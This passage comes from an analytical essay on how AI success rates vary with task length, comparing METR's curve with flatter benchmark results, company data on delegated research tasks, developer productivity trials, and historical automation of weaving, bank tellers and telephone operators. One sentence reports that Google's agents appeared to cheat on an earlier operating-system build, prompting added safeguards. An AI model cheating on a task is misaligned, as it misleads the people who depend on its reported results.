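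That stretch mainly affects estimates for systems of GPT-4's generation, which have horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems in the data, the new curves are nearly the same as METR's. But Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch between, say, one week and one month, a small improvement in AI could quadruple the horizon. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving.

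Errors in the human times are a separate problem. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's estimate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the confidence intervals around horizons widened by 14%. The possible 2.3-fold systematic error would matter more, because a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. It would not affect doubling times, since multiplying every task's length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number.

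An error that grew with task length would change the measured doubling time. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest testers, so that a task recorded as taking 10 hours would take a typical professional 20, while the times recorded for one-hour tasks are correct. If the measured horizon rose from one hour to 10, the true horizon would have risen from one hour to 20, and the true doubling time would be 23% shorter than the measured one.

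It also matters whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors who were new to METR's own code took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix the same problems. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If that ratio held more widely, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to two to eight hours of work by someone who already knows the code.

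### Ord's model and the fitted curve

Ord's half-life model assumes a constant risk of failure in every minute of a task, which would explain why AI fails more often at longer tasks. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is between a quarter and a sixth. The table compares the model with the type of curve METR uses, at β = 0.86.

| Task length | Success in Ord's model | Success on the logistic curve |
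|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 88% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 64% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 36% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 23% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 12% |

The logistic curve gives lower success rates than Ord's model for short tasks and much higher ones for long tasks. Its 99% horizon is about 1/200 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 in Ord's model.

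Differences between tasks could account for the gap. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate λ, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length T is then

∫ e^(−λT) · h e^(−λh) dλ = 1 / (1 + T/h),

which is METR's curve with β = 1. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, at the edge of the measured range. So Ord's model could hold for each task and still fail for the average, because the tasks that AI finds easy keep the average up at long lengths.

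Repeated runs can help distinguish this explanation from Ord's later one, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If every task of a given length were equally hard for GPT-5, six runs on the same task near its horizon would all succeed or all fail at most about 7% of the time. In METR's tests, that happened on about two-thirds of tasks. Even the mixture of failure rates above gives only 29% for tasks at the horizon. Across all 26 systems that Fithian and Nguyen studied, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result on every run, compared with the 60% or so expected if length alone determined a system's chance of success.

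Task length therefore predicts a system's success rate across a large group of METR's tasks much better than it predicts whether the system can do a particular one. Different systems also tend to fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in the original study.

AI systems can also recover from some mistakes, whereas Ord's model assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Kwa and colleagues examined about 30 failed runs by each of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that hadn't worked, but the later o1 did so only twice. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. As AI systems get better at noticing and repairing mistakes, a task's length should reduce their success rate less.

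### A nearly flat curve for text-based work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for the same relationship across most of the economy. They began with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation, and had GPT-4 pick the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then wrote at most two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 language models.

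People with experience of the work judged whether each example was realistic, reported how long it would take a person, and rated the models' responses from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the response without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. The final data cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Most examples take people between one and ten hours.

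Responses were usable without edits 60% of the time. They were at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7% of cases and better in 27%. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in task length divided the odds of success by about 1.3, compared with about seven on METR's curve. Dividing the odds by 1.3 lowers a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points.

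A time horizon means little on a curve this flat, because it depends so heavily on the required success rate. According to the fitted equation, the average model in the study has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds, though the second figure lies far outside the range of the data.

Mertens and colleagues call METR's steep pattern a "crashing wave", because models go from almost always failing at tasks of a given length to almost always succeeding within a short time. They call their own flat pattern a "rising tide". Models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. In about half of the occupation groups, length had no statistically significant effect, and even in the group with the steepest curve, a tenfold increase in length divided the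 odds of success by only 1.5.

Their study nevertheless found that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure. But a doubling takes much less progress on the flat curve than on METR's. AI needs to improve by only about two percentage points on the flat curve to do as well on tasks twice as long, whereas a doubling on METR's curve raises success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 64%.

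### Why the two curves differ

The most plausible explanation is that steps depend on one another more in METR's tasks than in text-based ones, since METR excludes work that people could easily divide. A long text-based task may be mostly separate pieces, such as the sections of a report or replies to many inquiries.

How people judge the result can widen this difference. Suppose AI does each part of a task correctly 90% of the time. A ten-part program that fails its test when any part is wrong passes only 35% of the time. If a reader accepts a ten-part report when at least eight parts are sound, the report passes 93% of the time, so it is no less likely to succeed than a single part, despite being ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues show that their slope can also be read as a measure of how many steps must follow from one another, though their results don't depend on this reading.

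The raters may also have overlooked mistakes. They read each response but did not have to use it, and errors are easier to miss in a long document than in a short one. A program that runs the code would catch many of them. The curve was slightly flatter when only ratings of 9 counted as success, so lenient standards alone can't explain its flatness. But a higher threshold would not correct for errors that raters missed altogether.

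Task selection could have affected the curves in both studies. One study used GPT-4 to screen out tasks for which a language model seemed to be of little use. If this removed long tasks more often than short ones, it made that study's curve flatter. METR's curve covers a narrow kind of work but a wide range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours.

Errors in the reported times would also flatten the curve, because some tasks recorded as long would really be short. But they could hide a curve as steep as METR's only if they made up about six-sevenths of the variation in reported times. That seems too much, even for times people estimated from memory.

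Combining fields also flattens the curve, because averaging steep curves with different horizons produces a flatter one. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But even if one standard deviation in horizon were a factor of 100, a tenfold increase in task length would still divide the average odds of success by about two, instead of 1.3. Nearly two-thirds of the variation in reported times would then have to be error to explain the remaining flatness. Differences between fields also can't easily explain why the curve stays flat within single groups of occupations.

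METR's work outside software gives mixed results. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential growth from different starting levels. But Fithian and Nguyen note that for questions about videos, METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success. Even in software, the relationship does not always hold. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, a rough guide to the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

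METR's curve probably predicts AI success rates reasonably well for long technical projects in which each step builds on earlier ones, but poorly for writing, advising and administration. The heavy tails in software budgets come mostly from that kind of technical project, especially if Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right that dependence between components causes the largest overruns.

### What each curve leaves for people

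The next table shows how differently the two curves distribute AI's failures. The METR-type curve has a 50% horizon of eight hours, as in the earlier examples, and the other curve is the average for the 41 models.

| Task length | Success on the METR-type curve | Success on the curve from Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 57% |
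| 40 hours | 20% | 53% |

On the METR-type curve, an employer can give AI the short tasks and keep the long ones for people. On the flat curve, AI fails at a quarter to a half of the tasks at every length, so the work left over includes tasks of all lengths. The employer then can't use length to decide what to delegate, and people have to check short tasks as well as long ones.

A flat curve also removes most of the gap between counting tasks and counting hours. In the earlier job, where the median task lasts one hour and task lengths have a spread of 1.5, AI completes 80% of the tasks but only 47% of the hours on the METR-type curve. On the flat curve, it completes 63% of the tasks and 57% of the hours. With a spread of 2, it still completes 52% of the hours. If AI's success barely depends on task length, a forecaster can use the task success rate as a rough estimate of the share of hours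 AI can complete and largely ignore the tail.

Progress would be slower under the flat curve, though. Under the METR-type curve, a year of 3.6-month doublings would cut the share of hours AI can't do from 53% to about 20%. Under the flat curve, a year at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured between mid-2024 and late 2025 would cut it from 43% to about 35%. They project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length, if the trend continues. Tadepalli's rule that the remaining human share shrinks at k times the horizon's growth rate would not apply to this kind of work, because a longer horizon would not mean that AI had taken over a whole band of tasks.

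### What would decide between them

Researchers could settle much of this by applying both methods to the same tasks. They could choose 100 one-hour tasks and 100 ten-hour tasks from the same occupations, time people doing them, and run several AI systems on each task more than once. If a system succeeded at about half of the tasks overall, its success rate would be about 46 percentage points higher on the short tasks than on the long ones under METR's slope, and about seven points higher under the flat slope. With 200 tasks, the standard error of this difference would be about seven points, small enough to tell the two predictions apart.

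Timing one person on each task would take about 1,100 hours, less than half the time Kwa and colleagues spent. Finding ten-hour tasks that represent ordinary work would be harder. Ordinary work includes tasks that need files, software or help from colleagues, which a written prompt tends to leave out.

To find out why the slopes differ, the researchers could have one group of workers rate each result after reading it and another group rate it after using it. A steeper curve in the second group would mean that the readers had missed errors in the long tasks. The researchers could also record which steps in each task depend on earlier ones. If tasks with many dependent steps had a steep curve and equally long tasks with few had a flat one, forecasters would need to know how much of each occupation's time goes into each kind of task.

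Tracking AI's success rate on a fixed set of day-long tasks would be a further test. At METR's slope and latest doubling time, the rate should rise from 20% to 80% in about 17 months. At the slope and pace that Mertens and colleagues found, the same rise would take nearly eight years.

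## Whether benchmark success carries over to real work

METR and Mertens et al. tested AI on tasks that researchers had selected or written. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published results from their own records of the work their staff hand to AI agents. These tasks are more realistic than a benchmark's because people needed the work done. But staff choose what to delegate, and usually nobody does the same task by hand for comparison.

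### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often AI agents complete, without human help, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

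Both rates rose about as fast as one would expect from METR's measurements. The last column of the table shows the expected rates, starting from the March rates and assuming METR's slope and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Estimated human time | March | October | October at METR's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 49% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 32% |

Success also fell with task length about as steeply as on METR's curve. Doubling a task's length divided the odds of success by 2 in March and by 1.6 in October, compared with 1.8 on METR's curve and less than 1.1 in the results of Mertens and colleagues.

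The horizon on the researchers' tasks was much shorter than on METR's. A curve through the two October success rates reaches 50% at a little over two hours. GPT-5 had about the same horizon on METR's tasks 14 months earlier, and METR's latest estimate for leading models is about a work week. In the terms of Thomas Kwa's reply to Ho, the researchers' tasks were harder by a factor of about 18, which amounts to a delay of 15 months at the recent pace of progress.

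The kind of task affected success more than doubling its length would. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model for its users. On METR's curve, success drops that much when a task becomes about 17 times as long. EconoTimes does not report how long each kind of task takes people, so some of the difference may come from length.

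### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI described its method in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) and updated it for the November comparison. In the September version, an AI agent classified a task as a success or a failure if it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI measured difficulty by estimated human time.

OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make its published success rate too high or too low. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

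A rate that counts only unaided successes also omits useful work. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was also true of the tasks behind the 13% rate for March, agents completed at least another 13% of tasks with help. That work may also have saved researchers time, depending on how much help the agents needed.

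Companies may also disagree about what counts as help. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues give an example from Google, which reported that its agents had built an operating system with no further guidance or corrections from a person, but did not define that standard. Google's software could stop and restart agents that got stuck, and its staff had added safeguards and rerun the task after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier attempt.

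OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated to agents between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that choosing better tasks to delegate could explain part of the improvement. Agents did more monitoring work between January and August, and monitoring is a kind of task they do well. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate.

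The 46% also leaves out everything researchers kept for themselves, so it is not a share of OpenAI's research work. In September, high-level planning still accounted for very little of what agents produced. Anthropic's measure is closer to an hours-weighted share because it weights each task by the time it takes people. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

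### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Ramez Naam used the same OpenAI report to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. Naam predicted how METR would rate a model from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records for the same models, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's records. The *AI 2027* scenario was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

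The index gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which means agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google's safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

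Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. That seems to conflict with the previous table, in which success on longer tasks rose at almost exactly METR's pace. But both can be true, as the curves through OpenAI's March and October rates show:

| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March | October |
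|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curves far below the two-hour tasks they are based on, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. So Naam's evidence counts more against forecasts in which people stop checking AI's work than against those in which they keep checking it.

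### Whether the data can answer Naam's critics

Critics have explained the gap in several ways that would leave METR's trend intact. One explanation is that some of the tasks researchers delegated were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to find an improvement that no method would produce.

Impossible tasks reduce an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it needs to succeed at all of the others. The table shows the factor by which impossible tasks shorten the measured horizon on a curve with METR's slope.

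| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 33 | 1.7 |

If 19% of delegated tasks were impossible, that alone would account for Naam's factor of 33. A share that large is plausible, because even carefully prepared benchmarks can contain many faulty tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI audited the popular coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

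Impossible tasks explain much less of the gap at 50% success. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's curve would complete about 73% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks if 19% of them were impossible, but the actual rate was 46%. About half of the tasks would have to be impossible to lower the rate that far. The share of monitoring tasks that are impossible can't be above 21%, because agents succeeded at 79% of them. OpenAI could estimate the true share of impossible tasks by having researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

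Critics also question the ECI, because a model's benchmark scores may not convert accurately into a time horizon. The work-week horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured allows a partial check. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, they are about seven to ten hours, well below the ECI's 26.7 hours for September. Using this range instead would cut Naam's ratio of 133 for OpenAI to between 33 and 50. The ECI therefore seems to exaggerate Naam's largest ratios, but a wide gap remains without it.

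As agents improve, people may give them harder work. A two-hour task from October could be more difficult than a two-hour task from March, which would make progress look slower than it is. This can't be checked from the published rates, because they group tasks only by length. OpenAI could test it by giving its March tasks to its October agents.

METR's tasks may also be easier than research because they are tidier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that when METR first published its results, no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer. METR rated messiness by features that make tasks more like real work. Those models are now old, but the result suggests why people working on ordinary projects could see AI succeed less often than METR does.

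Finally, OpenAI and Google may be behind Anthropic. At the recent pace, Anthropic would have to be 18 months ahead to account for a 33-fold gap. Anthropic has not published success rates by task length, and it redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative in assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But companies report results on the same set of paid freelance projects, which gives a rough idea of Anthropic's lead.

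### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

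Because the projects stayed the same, the rise can't come from changes in what people delegate. The rise was also faster than METR's trend, since a rate of 2.5% would grow to about 16% in a year on METR's slope and at the latest doubling time. Naam's growing gap therefore doesn't appear on these projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or joining a team, so the projects are simpler than a laboratory's research in that respect.

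Anthropic's lead looks real but far too small to explain the 33-fold gap in Naam's result. Fable 5.2's odds of success are about 2.6 times those of GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to a horizon three times as long on METR's curve.

The index gives each project a pass or a fail, so an animation with one unusable scene scores the same as an empty folder. This is a sensible measure for a client who wants to replace the freelancer, but it understates the time AI saves a freelancer who could fix the scene in an hour.

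An all-or-nothing score can also rise suddenly. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with the same chance of going right, and a client accepts it only if all ten do. Raising each part's chance from 69% to 92% raises the project's chance of success from 2.5% to 41.3%. On this model, agents in 2025 could already do most of the parts, though they almost never delivered an acceptable project.

Success at 41.3% of projects could also mean much less than 41.3% of the work, because the projects vary widely in length. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and the average one took 28.9. If project lengths are log-normal, these figures imply a spread of about 1.4, close to the spread of tasks in the SiP and CESAW records, and the longest 9% of projects contain half of the hours. Fable 5.2 would then have done about 6% of the hours if it succeeded only at the shortest 41.3% of projects, and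 about 41% if length made no difference to its success. Results for each project would show where in that range the true figure lies, but Anthropic's overall score doesn't.

### Experiments with software developers

Even a complete set of project scores would not measure how much AI helps people who work alongside it. METR's horizon tests don't measure this either, because people do the tasks without AI and agents get no human help, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR's Joel Becker.

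Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of developers working with AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 issues, the same ones whose lengths Tadepalli compared, from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each issue, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Issues took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

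The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's abilities. But it still shows that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That shows how highly researchers value the agents, but it may not show how much the agents help, since METR's developers also valued tools that were slowing them down.

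Other early experiments found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics company. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, and less experienced developers gained more.

Familiarity with the code may explain much of the difference from METR's trial, since maintainers were much faster than newcomers in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues. An AI that works like a capable newcomer can speed up other newcomers but slow down a maintainer who has to explain the project to it.

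METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate ruled out a slowdown of up to 9%.

The larger problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

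The missing tasks are likely to be the ones on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the measured saving is about 7%. METR therefore believes the true speedup was larger than its estimate, and it has been changing its method.

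Agents make such trials even harder. A developer may run several at once and do other work while they finish, so the time spent on a single task is hard to define. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. An experiment would have to give whole teams different access to AI for weeks and compare everything they produced.

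### More code than releases

Without randomized trials, researchers have used records of what developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

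The stable reversal rate is evidence that developers didn't meet the target with broken code, but it doesn't show that the company got twice as much useful software. Developers who have to double their pull requests can split one change into two, and a faulty change counts as a reversal only if someone notices the fault and reverts the change.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

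One interpretation uses Amdahl's law. A 180% rise means that developers write code 2.8 times as fast. If nothing else about a release got faster, a 30% rise in releases implies that coding had made up about 36% of the work. Review, testing, design and coordination would make up the other 64%, so even instant coding could raise releases by only 56%. On this interpretation, Demirer, Musolff and Yang observed the bottleneck that economists expect, in work that coding benchmarks don't test.

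Review is the most obvious candidate, because producing more manuscripts or code gives someone more to check. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model in October 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. It made further corrections later that month.

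But the 64% depends on the assumption that each release still needs the same amount of coding. The two growth rates imply that coding activity per release more than doubled. Developers might be putting more features into each release, or AI might write longer code for the same feature or make more small changes before getting it right. People may also use AI to start projects they would never have attempted by hand, and then abandon them. In that case AI has added new work, and the gap is weak evidence of how long the old work takes.

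Delay could also contribute to the gap. If a release takes months to prepare, code written with this year's agents will appear in next year's releases, and the gap will close without any change in how people work. The flat downloads could mean that the releases add little of value, but users also have limited time to try new software, however good it is.

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If review is the bottleneck, finished code should wait longer for approval than it did before AI. If releases have grown, the number of features in each should have risen with the amount of code. If the delay is temporary, releases should speed up later even if coding activity stops growing. Researchers could test these predictions by following individual changes from the first line of code to release.

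OpenAI's records have the same weakness as data on coding activity. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase, and the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed complained that agents had poor research judgment and produced "AI slop". The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

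Evidence that people have stopped doing some work is more convincing. In its September report, OpenAI said researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI could tell, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving other systems.

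## What earlier automation did to the work that remained

The OpenAI team that no longer had to hold office hours found other work to do. Automation has changed whole occupations in the same way since the 18th century, and records show what happened to many of the workers.

James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Many had disappeared, usually because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, mainly to automation. In 2013, Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers, but people still worked in all 37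 three years later.

Bessen's count has the same weakness as a task success rate, because it gives every occupation equal weight. An occupation that has lost most of its workers, such as telephone operator, still counts as a survivor. The count is good evidence that machines rarely take over every task in a job, but it doesn't show how many people still work in a job once it is mostly automated.

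### Weaving

During the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Each weaver could produce 50 times as much cloth per hour, but sales grew by even more than that. Bessen explains that automation made cloth much cheaper, so people bought far more of it.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε here. If ε is 1, halving the price doubles sales. Suppose machines cut the labor in each unit to a fraction a of its former level, and the price falls in proportion. Sales then grow by a factor of a^(−ε), and total labor changes by a factor of

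a × a^(−ε) = a^(1−ε).

The table applies this to a 98% cut in labor, so that a is 0.02.

| Price elasticity ε | Sales, compared with before | Total labor, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 14% |
| 0.8 | 23 times | 46% |
| 1 | 50 times | 100% |
| 1.2 | 109 times | 219% |

Small differences in the elasticity of demand determine whether an occupation shrinks by half or doubles. In practice, the price of cloth falls less than the labor needed to make it, because cloth also requires cotton and looms. But a growing population buys more cloth at any price.

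Elasticity can also change. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen examined two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. At first, automation increased employment because lower prices attracted many new buyers. Once people had most of the cloth, steel or cars they wanted, further automation reduced employment.

The weavers' remaining work changed too. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, found that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who spent less time monitoring each loom, rather than from inventions. A forecast that assumed a fixed time for the remaining tasks would have missed this gain.

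British weavers fared worse, and their case shows that an industry can employ more people while those with the old skills lose their living. When factories began to mechanize spinning in the 1780s, they produced far more yarn, and demand for hand-loom weavers soared, as Allen (2016) describes in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. Cotton grew from 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813, according to the MIT Stone Center (2026). Although weaving had become the bottleneck, cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Power looms then took over the weaving as well, and many hand-loom weavers ended up poor or unemployed.

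### Bank tellers

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite cash machines. The United States had 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). A transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter.

As cash machines spread, the number of tellers in the average urban branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, according to Bessen (2015) in *Toil and Technology*. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Together, these changes imply that the total number of urban tellers fell by about 7%, compared with 35% per branch. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, points out that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. Autor adds that tellers spent less time handling cash and more time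 selling loans, credit cards and investments.

Total teller employment held up until about 2010. The trade association CCIA says it grew from about 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000, but the size of that increase is uncertain. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a fall of nearly 30% since 2010, to just over 340,000, which implies fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010.

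The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035.

Oks attributes the decline to smartphones. Cash machines had taken over some counter tasks, but banking apps gave customers little reason to visit a branch. Branch numbers peaked just as smartphones were spreading, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that phones caused the whole decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

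In 2005, someone estimating how much of a teller's job still needed a human would have listed the tasks that cash machines couldn't do and found plenty. The estimate could have been correct and still have given a poor forecast, because customers found a way to bank that didn't involve those tasks, so no machine had to learn them.

### Telephone operators

Automation came much closer to replacing telephone operators completely. In 1920 they made up about 2% of working women in the United States. An operator at a local switchboard connected each call by plugging in a wire, and some handled 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times, which left 12 to 18 seconds per call. Judged by task length, this should have been one of the easiest jobs to automate.

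Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of the mechanical telephone switch to 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. It had converted 32% of its telephones to dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and it finished in June 1978, almost 90 years after the switch was invented.

Early switches performed poorly, but much of the delay in replacing operators came from everything else that depended on them. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, billing and staffing, and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities were also used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters on the dial to let them dial the first letters of the name.

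The savings also depended on the size of the town. N subscribers have N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Manual switching became slow and expensive in large cities but worked well in small towns, where AT&T had little reason to replace it until the equipment improved or the town grew.

After two or three years of preparation, engineers switched a city over in a few minutes by moving the wires from the old equipment to the new. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators in the city immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Because this work was harder, telephone companies gave it to more experienced staff, who tended to be older.

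Feigenbaum and Gross traced what happened to the others using family trees from a genealogy website, which let them follow women from one census to the next even if they had changed their names at marriage. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that didn't. Ten years later, operators in the cities that switched were eight percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, a drop of about a third from the share who would otherwise have stayed. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to have any job. Among those still working, more had moved to lower-paying occupations.

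Younger women who might have become operators did better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as firms finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

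### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but hospitals still wanted more radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) that training programs offered a record 1,208 positions that year and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of radiologists had grown 55% since Hinton's prediction, according to Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Hinton told Lohr that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

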